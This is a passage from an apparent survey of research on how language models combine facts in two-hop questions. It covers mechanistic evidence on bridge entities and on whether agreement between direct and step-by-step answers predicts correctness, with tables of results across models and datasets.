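Storage can't fully explain the failures, however, because some models fail even when the prompt contains both facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens. In his two-hop test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people, then matches three more people to them by shared birth year. The model must give the birth year of one person in the second group. Picking one of the three years at random scores 33.3%.

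Nearly all the models stayed within five points of that. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, which is what a model would score if it followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. But when the prompt stated the birth year of the person asked about and contained no unrelated text, all the models trained on one trillion tokens repeated it at least 99% of the time.

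These models had only been pretrained, with no later training to follow instructions or reason. Detkov and colleagues' much more heavily trained models answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt supplied the facts. Allen-Zhu's result therefore shows how slowly a model learns from ordinary web text to join two statements, and does not set a limit for models of that size. It also means that a lightly trained model's failure to combine stored facts could have two causes, since the model may be unable to link even facts given in the prompt. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining.

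### Right answers without a visible bridge entity

The two-step account describes only one way to reach a right answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens on Llama 3 3B to look for the intermediate value in questions that the model answered correctly. For questions asking for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, the English antonym appeared clearly in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. For questions asking for the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director.

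In 82% of examples, the signal for an intermediate value was either very weak or strong. The strength of that signal explained only about 22% of the differences in accuracy between tasks, so the model could reach right answers whether the signal was weak or strong.

How the model represented the words predicted its route better. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted one simple transformation from the vector of the starting word to the vector of the final answer. Where the transformation fit well, the model tended to skip the intermediate value. How well it fit explained about 65% of the differences between tasks in the strength of the signal, though there were only 12 tasks.

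The model could represent the director in a form that the logit lens can't read, so the lack of a signal doesn't prove that the model skipped that step. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second decoding method and by altering the vectors, which makes that explanation less likely. Their prompts may also have encouraged the direct route, because they gave pairs of films and years without mentioning directors. Biran and colleagues spelled out both relations in their questions, which could be one reason why they found the two steps more regularly.

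Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, show how a direct route can arise from separate facts. They trained networks on single facts that lead from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, with no composed questions, and tested them on the step from *a* to *c*. The networks failed until the researchers added an "identity bridge", a set of trivial examples whose input and correct output are both *b*.

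Even a one-layer network could then answer, although it has no later layer in which to carry out a second step. In this simplified network, each token contributes a list of scores for all the possible outputs, and the network adds the lists:

scores(*a*, *r*₁, *r*₂) = *w*(*a*) + *w*(*r*₁) + *w*(*r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two relations and *w*(*x*) is the list for token *x*. The relations only determine which type of output gets a high score. The preference for the right answer *c* has to come from *w*(*a*), even though no training example ever paired *a* with *c*.

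Training on the first fact makes *w*(*a*) favour *b*. Training on the second fact makes *w*(*b*) favour *c*, and the identity bridge makes it favour *b* as well. Because *w*(*a*) and *w*(*b*) now both favour *b*, and training tends towards solutions that reuse a few patterns across many tokens, *w*(*a*) also comes to favour *c*. The network never computes *b* when it answers, because training has in effect already combined the two facts.

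The method works best on simple data. Accuracy was nearly perfect with one kind of first relation but fell steadily as the number rose to nine. Accuracy declined similarly in deeper transformers, so Lin and colleagues suspected that these models used the same direct route. When Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples on their own data, which had 20 relations that could occur at either hop, accuracy was zero without composed training questions.

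*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that identity examples are necessary for two-hop reasoning, but only for a simplified model and training procedure. The looped networks and the shifted facts both led to correct two-hop answers without such examples.

When a model answers both sub-questions and the full question correctly, it may have recalled one fact and used it to find the next, or it may have gone straight from the question to the answer. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo usually began to answer a composed question correctly only after it had learned both facts. This is good evidence that the answer depended on both, but a direct association formed during training would show the same timing.

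The order of the steps is also in dispute. Lin and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which the final answer sometimes became detectable in earlier layers than the bridge entity. This contradicts a strict version of the two-step account.

### From small networks to large models

With small networks, researchers can know which facts a model has practised and change one thing at a time, but the training data is unlike ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues trained their network on about seven composed questions for every practised fact. According to earlier work they cite, a network of this kind starts to answer new two-hop questions only when this ratio exceeds about 5.4, while the facts behind one dataset based on Wikipedia had a ratio of about 0.5. To test natural language, Zhang and colleagues had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata.

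Ordinary text also mixes conditions that the experiments keep separate. A large model may be trained on the same fact thousands of times, sometimes alone and sometimes as part of a longer description, and it may store copies in several layers. This should lead to partial success, as seen in large models, rather than the all-or-nothing results in small networks. GPT-4o, for example, combined facts it knew far more often when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year. Perhaps writers often state facts about a country they have described but not named, and seldom list the prizewinners of a year they have described only as someone's year of birth. This is a guess, but Zhang and colleagues' results would suggest it.

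Other results from large models are harder to explain this way. For example, filler tokens helped Gemini 3 Pro answer two-hop questions. Filler tokens go through the same layers as other tokens, and information still moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so filler can't take the bridge entity back to the early layers. On the questions the model got right only with filler, the later layers must have been able to reach the second fact, unless the extra tokens helped the model find the bridge entity sooner. Some failures in large models therefore have little to do with where the second fact is stored.

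The OLMo models could allow a closer test because their training text is public. Researchers could pick facts that a model recalls equally well and sort them by how often the text uses them as the second step of a longer description. If Zhang and colleagues' explanation holds for large models, that frequency should predict success on new composed questions, and how often the text uses a fact as the first step should matter much less.

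## Agreement between direct and chain answers

Anyone can ask a model a multi-hop question, then ask it the sub-questions in order, and see whether the direct answer and the chain answer agree. This requires no reference answers or access to the network itself, although researchers need reference answers, and sometimes network access, to explain why the answers differ. The comparison could warn users of errors on questions nobody has checked, as long as agreement is related to correctness.

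### What agreement is evidence of

Madhwal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro when the artist who did the cover art of *The Savage Frontier* was born. It correctly gave Larry Elmore's birth date, 5 August 1948. When it worked through the sub-questions, it named a different artist, Keith Parkinson, and gave his birth date instead. The two answers disagreed even though the direct one was right. They would have agreed on a wrong date if the model had relied on Parkinson both times.

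Agreement is therefore evidence of a right answer only to the extent that wrong answers seldom coincide. Let *R* be the share of questions on which both answers are right and *W* the share on which both are wrong, and suppose that the two wrong answers match in a fraction *m* of the latter. If each question has one right answer, then

P(direct answer right | answers agree) = *R* / (*R* + *mW*).

Suppose that the direct and chain answers are both right on 40% of questions and both wrong on another 40%. If the two wrong answers match a tenth of the time, a direct answer that agrees with the chain answer is right 91% of the time. If they always match, as they must on yes/no questions, the figure is 50%. Open questions have many possible wrong answers, so two unrelated guesses rarely match. But a false fact that the model has stored can make the direct and chain answers wrong in the same way.

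*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a related test that compares confidence instead of answers. By the product rule, a model that is 90% confident in its first sub-answer, and 80% confident in the second given the first, should be 72% confident in its answer to the whole question. This assumes that the model answers the whole question correctly exactly when it gets both hops right, which fails if the model can reach the right answer by a shortcut.

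### Three ways of asking 1,433 questions

Madhwal and colleagues took their questions from Bamboogle, CRAG, FRAMES, HotpotQA, Mintaka and MuSiQue, and asked them closed-book. Each of the nine models answered each question in three ways:

- **Direct:** it received only the composed question.
- **Listed steps:** it received all the sub-questions at once and answered them in a single response. The researchers call this "Assistive".
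- **Chain:** it answered one sub-question per query, with its own earlier answers filled in. They call this "Incremental".

The table averages their results over the six datasets, giving each dataset equal weight. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Direct correct | Listed steps correct | Chain correct | Direct and chain agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 32 | 27 | 21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17 | 27 | 24 | 18 |
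| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 32 | 35 | 24 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24 | 36 | 34 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32 | 43 | 44 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 52 | 52 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65 | 62 | 62 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 71 | 67 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73 | 73 | 69 | 78 |

The listed steps raised the accuracy of the six open models by 10 to 12 points on average. The biggest single gain came from the chain, which raised Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy on Bamboogle from 31.7% to 61.0%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less than one point from the listed steps, and the chain lowered their accuracy by three to four points.

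Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have internalised the reasoning that decomposition supplies. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.1 is that it ran with its reasoning effort set to medium, so it could work through the steps before giving even its direct answer. A small part of the smaller models' gains may also come from worked examples rather than decomposition, because the prompts with listed steps included such examples and the direct prompts did not.

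### Agreement among right and wrong answers

Agreement, shown in the last column of the table, rises with accuracy, but this alone doesn't show that agreement identifies correct answers, because if a model is usually right both ways, its direct and chain answers must often match. The researchers measure the connection between agreement and correctness with their reliability multiplier, the ratio of correct direct answers that agree to correct ones that don't. With chain answers, it ranged from 0.5 to 6.5 for the three smallest models and from 3.2 to 27.7 for GPT-5.1. With listed steps, it reached 42.0 for GPT-5.1 and 50.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both on Mintaka.

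These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the multiplier leaves out the wrong answers. GPT-5.1 answered 86.2% of the Mintaka questions correctly, and its direct answers agreed with its listed-steps answers on 93.6%. With the multiplier of 42, these figures imply that about two-thirds of its wrong direct answers agreed as well. For a strong model on easy questions, disagreement is more informative than agreement. GPT-5.1's direct answer was right about 90% of the time when the answers agreed, only slightly above its overall accuracy, and about 31% of the time when they disagreed.

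For a weak model, agreement can be more informative than disagreement. Qwen3 8B answered only 15 of the 123 Bamboogle questions correctly (12%). Its direct and chain answers agreed on 18 questions, and 13 of those answers were right (72%). Only 2 of the other 105 were right, but disagreement added little information because most of the model's answers were wrong anyway.

Both signals were weaker on MuSiQue, the hardest dataset for GPT-5.1. The model's direct answer was right about 69% of the time when it agreed with the chain answer and 32% when it didn't.

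### Abstaining when the answers disagree

Madhwal and colleagues turned this into a rule under which the model outputs "I don't know" instead of its direct answer when the two answers disagree. They tested how well the rule detects wrong direct answers. Here, precision is the share of abstentions where the direct answer was wrong, recall is the share of wrong direct answers that led to an abstention, and F1 combines the two with the same formula as before.

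They also report AUROC, which measures how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones. For a rule that either abstains or doesn't, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it rejects and the share of right answers it accepts. A rule that ignores the question scores 0.50.

One baseline follows the model's answer with the question "Are you sure?" Another allows "I don't know" as an answer and includes 15 worked examples, four of them questions the model had got wrong. The table gives F1 and then AUROC for GPT-5.1. The column for always abstaining follows from the model's error rates and isn't from the paper.

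| Dataset | Always abstain | "Are you sure?" | "I don't know" | Disagreement, listed steps | Disagreement, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.27 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.72 |
| CRAG | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.49 / 0.65 |
| FRAMES | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.75 |
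| Mintaka | 0.24 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.68 |
| MuSiQue | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.68 |

Disagreement between the direct and chain answers had a higher F1 for detecting errors than asking "Are you sure?" on every dataset except CRAG. The advantage was larger for Llama 3.3 70B. On Bamboogle, disagreement with listed steps detected 90% of that model's errors, while "Are you sure?" detected 37%.

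When most of a model's answers are wrong, though, any rule that abstains often gets a high F1. With Qwen3 8B on Bamboogle, the disagreement rule scored 0.93, but always abstaining would have scored 0.94. AUROC doesn't have this problem, and the rule's AUROC in that case was 0.82. Across the six datasets, its AUROC with listed steps ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.71 to 0.91 for Llama 3.3 70B, so disagreement is evidence that an answer is wrong, but far from conclusive.

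A harder test is whether decomposition adds anything beyond repeating the original question. If direct and chain answers disagreed only because of random error, repeating the composed question would reveal that error too. The researchers sampled seven direct answers per question and counted how many matched the most common one. AUROC, averaged over three datasets, was as follows:

| Model | Seven direct answers | Disagreement, listed steps |
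|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Only Llama benefited greatly from decomposition, and the strongest of the four models did slightly better with repetition. The two methods used similar numbers of tokens. Decomposition into listed steps used 5.6 times as many as a direct answer, and repetition used 6.5 times as many.

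Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, found clearer evidence that decomposition helps predict whether an answer is right. They compared direct and chain answers from twelve models on HotpotQA, MuSiQue, StrategyQA and DROP, using two-step decompositions from existing annotations. They first predicted whether each direct answer was right from the agreement among three sampled answers that included written reasoning. Adding the agreement between direct and chain answers as a second predictor raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the dataset.

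Some of that gain may come from the choice of baseline. The researchers were predicting whether the direct answer was correct, but the baseline only checked whether three samples with written reasoning agreed with each other. Those samples could all agree and still differ from the direct answer. The other method compared the direct answer itself with the chain answer.

### Disagreements in which both answers are wrong

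When a model's direct answer disagrees with its listed-steps answer, a user might switch to the one reached through the sub-questions. Madhwal and colleagues broke down these disagreements to see whether switching would help.

| Outcome | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only the listed-steps answer is right | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Only the direct answer is right | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Both are wrong | 67.1% | 66.5% |

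When the direct and chain answers disagree, switching to the chain answer would break about as many answers as it fixed. Abstaining makes more sense, since both answers are wrong in about two-thirds of these cases. That share may be somewhat too high, because the paper's figures don't quite match. On FRAMES, for example, GPT-5.1's direct answer is wrong in 81% of disagreements according to this breakdown, but 66% according to the abstention results.

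The researchers attribute cases where both the direct and chain answers are wrong to missing knowledge. This explanation fits a question about the grandfather of an obscure historical figure, where Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't name even the father. It fits less clearly for a question about the area of the largest city in Punjab. GPT-5.1 identified the city as Lahore but gave its area as 159 km² directly and 1,772 km² through the sub-questions, against a reference answer of 310 km². A city's area depends on where one draws the boundary, so the errors may come partly from the question itself.

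### Stable errors

The disagreement rule can't catch an error when the direct and chain answers are the same. With listed steps, the rule missed 37% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers on Bamboogle, 60% on CRAG and 68% on Mintaka. Also asking "Are you sure?" helps, because a model sometimes repeats a wrong answer but then responds "no". On CRAG, abstaining after either a disagreement or a "no" gave an F1 of 0.75 and an AUROC of 0.81, better than either signal alone.

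Other researchers have studied such errors by repeating or rewording a single question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in 15 further samples. Self-consistent errors were about as common in larger Qwen and Llama models as in smaller ones, or slightly more common, while other errors became much rarer with size. A detector based on how much the samples vary had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. It fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because their samples don't vary.

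Splitting a question into sub-questions should catch some errors that repeating the question misses. If the wording of the composed question always prompts the same wrong answer, asking for the bridge entity first may lead the model to a different one. But if the model has stored a false fact that both the direct answer and the chain depend on, the chain will repeat the error. Even a model that combined facts perfectly would make this second kind of error.

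How often a model repeats the same error when the prompt changes depends on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the form of the prompt, for instance by reordering the answer options. Models scored about 25% to 30% on both Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Their answers to more than half of the Med-HALT questions changed with the prompt, while most of their errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same. Agreement between direct and chain answers is therefore the weakest evidence of correctness where the training text repeats a mistake.

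Strong models can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 sampled answers to difficult four-option science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of the sets, and 36% of its majority answers in those sets were wrong.

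A second model may catch errors that the first makes repeatedly. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. But different models' errors aren't independent. Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict.

### Whether sub-answers help people judge an answer

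The abstention rule uses only the two final answers. A person who reads the sub-answers might notice more, such as an obviously wrong bridge entity. Xie and colleagues tested this with their T5 and BART models, which had not been trained on sub-questions.

| Model | Composed questions right / wrong | Sub-answers right when the whole is right | Sub-answers right when the whole is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
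| T5 | 617 / 59 | 85.1% | 64.4% |
| BART | 597 / 79 | 85.6% | 60.8% |

Wrong sub-answers are only a weak sign that the main answer may be wrong, because most sub-answers were right even when the main answer was wrong. A reader without reference answers also has to judge whether the sub-answers are right.

The researchers then asked 50 people to predict whether T5's main answers were correct. Half of the 100 answers were correct, so guessing would score 50%.

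| What people saw besides the composed question | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| T5's answer | 58.2% |
| T5's answer and the sub-questions | 56.6% |
| T5's answer, the sub-questions and its sub-answers | 63.5% |
| The sub-questions and T5's sub-answers | 53.1% |
| The passages, the sub-questions and T5's sub-answers | 57.0% |

The sub-answers helped people judge the main answer, but only when they could compare the two. Sub-questions alone didn't help, so the benefit didn't come from clarifying the composed question. The benefit was modest and came almost entirely from spotting wrong answers. People spotted 45% of wrong answers with the sub-answers, up from about a third with the main answer alone. They accepted about 82% of right answers with the sub-answers and 83% without.

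The quality of the sub-questions also mattered. This test used sub-questions written by a model that had received hints about the intended steps, which the researchers call "silver" because people didn't write them. With sub-questions from three ordinary decomposition systems, participants' predictions were correct 58.3% of the time for ModularQA, 57.7% for DecompRC and 53.1% for ONUS. ModularQA and DecompRC were therefore no better than showing the answer alone, and ONUS may have misled people. The comparison is rough because these three scores come from different participants and cover only 60 of the 100 questions.

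Better models have probably made this less of a problem. Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B write decompositions, checked 120 by hand, and found that 103 were valid. They didn't report how well the abstention rule works with these decompositions.

### Why the relation differs between studies

In *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering*, Gandhi, Gul and colleagues (2022) found that three video models' answers tended to be less accurate where they were more consistent. They built AGQA-Decomp, which splits 2.3 million questions about videos into networks of sub-questions, and checked whether each model's answers within a network contradicted each other. For example, if a model answers that a person is touching something, it should also answer that a person exists. Across these networks, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was −0.21 for HCRN, −0.42 for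 PSAC and −0.53 for HME.

Gandhi and colleagues attribute much of this to a bias towards "no". On questions about whether a person has some relation to an object, HME was right 99% of the time when the answer was "no" and 3% of the time when it was "yes". A model that keeps answering "no" seldom contradicts itself, but "no" was correct less often in these networks because the rules for filling in sub-answers mostly carried over "yes" answers.

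Low accuracy can have a similar effect on yes/no questions even without such a bias. Suppose that the direct and chain answers each have a probability *a* of being right and that their errors are independent. Then

P(right | agree) = *a*² / (*a*² + (1 − *a*)²).

At 70% accuracy, direct and chain answers that agree are right 84% of the time. At 50%, agreement carries no information about whether an answer is right, and at 40% it is a sign of error, with only 31% of agreeing answers right. The three video models scored close to 50% on most types of yes/no question, so consistency was of little use for judging their answers.

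Agreement between direct and chain answers can also predict correctness on yes/no questions and visual tasks. Bottman and colleagues found this on StrategyQA, which consists of yes/no questions. Yang, Yan and Agrawal (2024), in *Decompose and Compare Consistency*, tested three models on six tasks with pictures, and trusted an answer only if it matched one derived from the sub-answers. For Idefics2, the best version of this rule misclassified 30.5% of the answers, whereas trusting every answer would have misclassified 40.2%. For InternVL, the most accurate of the three models, the figures were 26.8% and 32.1%.

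The strongest correlations between agreement and accuracy come from comparing whole models rather than single answers. Across the twelve models Bottman and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.94, depending on the dataset. They could predict a new model's accuracy from its agreement rate to within 3 points on average. This helps rank models without reference answers, but the correlation would be high even if agreement were a poor guide to which of a model's answers were right, because direct and chain answers agree more often in accurate models.

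Chen and colleagues also found a nearly linear relation across versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on arithmetic. They replaced part of an expression such as (2 × 3) + (6/2) with the model's own answer to that part, and checked whether the final answer stayed the same. Even the best models were consistent less than half the time on arithmetic, and less than 65% of the time when translating questions about US geography into database queries. In 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the model had solved the part correctly but gave two different final answers.

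Their measure also requires a correct answer to the replaced part, so some of its link with accuracy comes from how it is defined. The same model can therefore score much lower on consistency by this measure than by Madhwal and colleagues', and its score will track its accuracy more closely.
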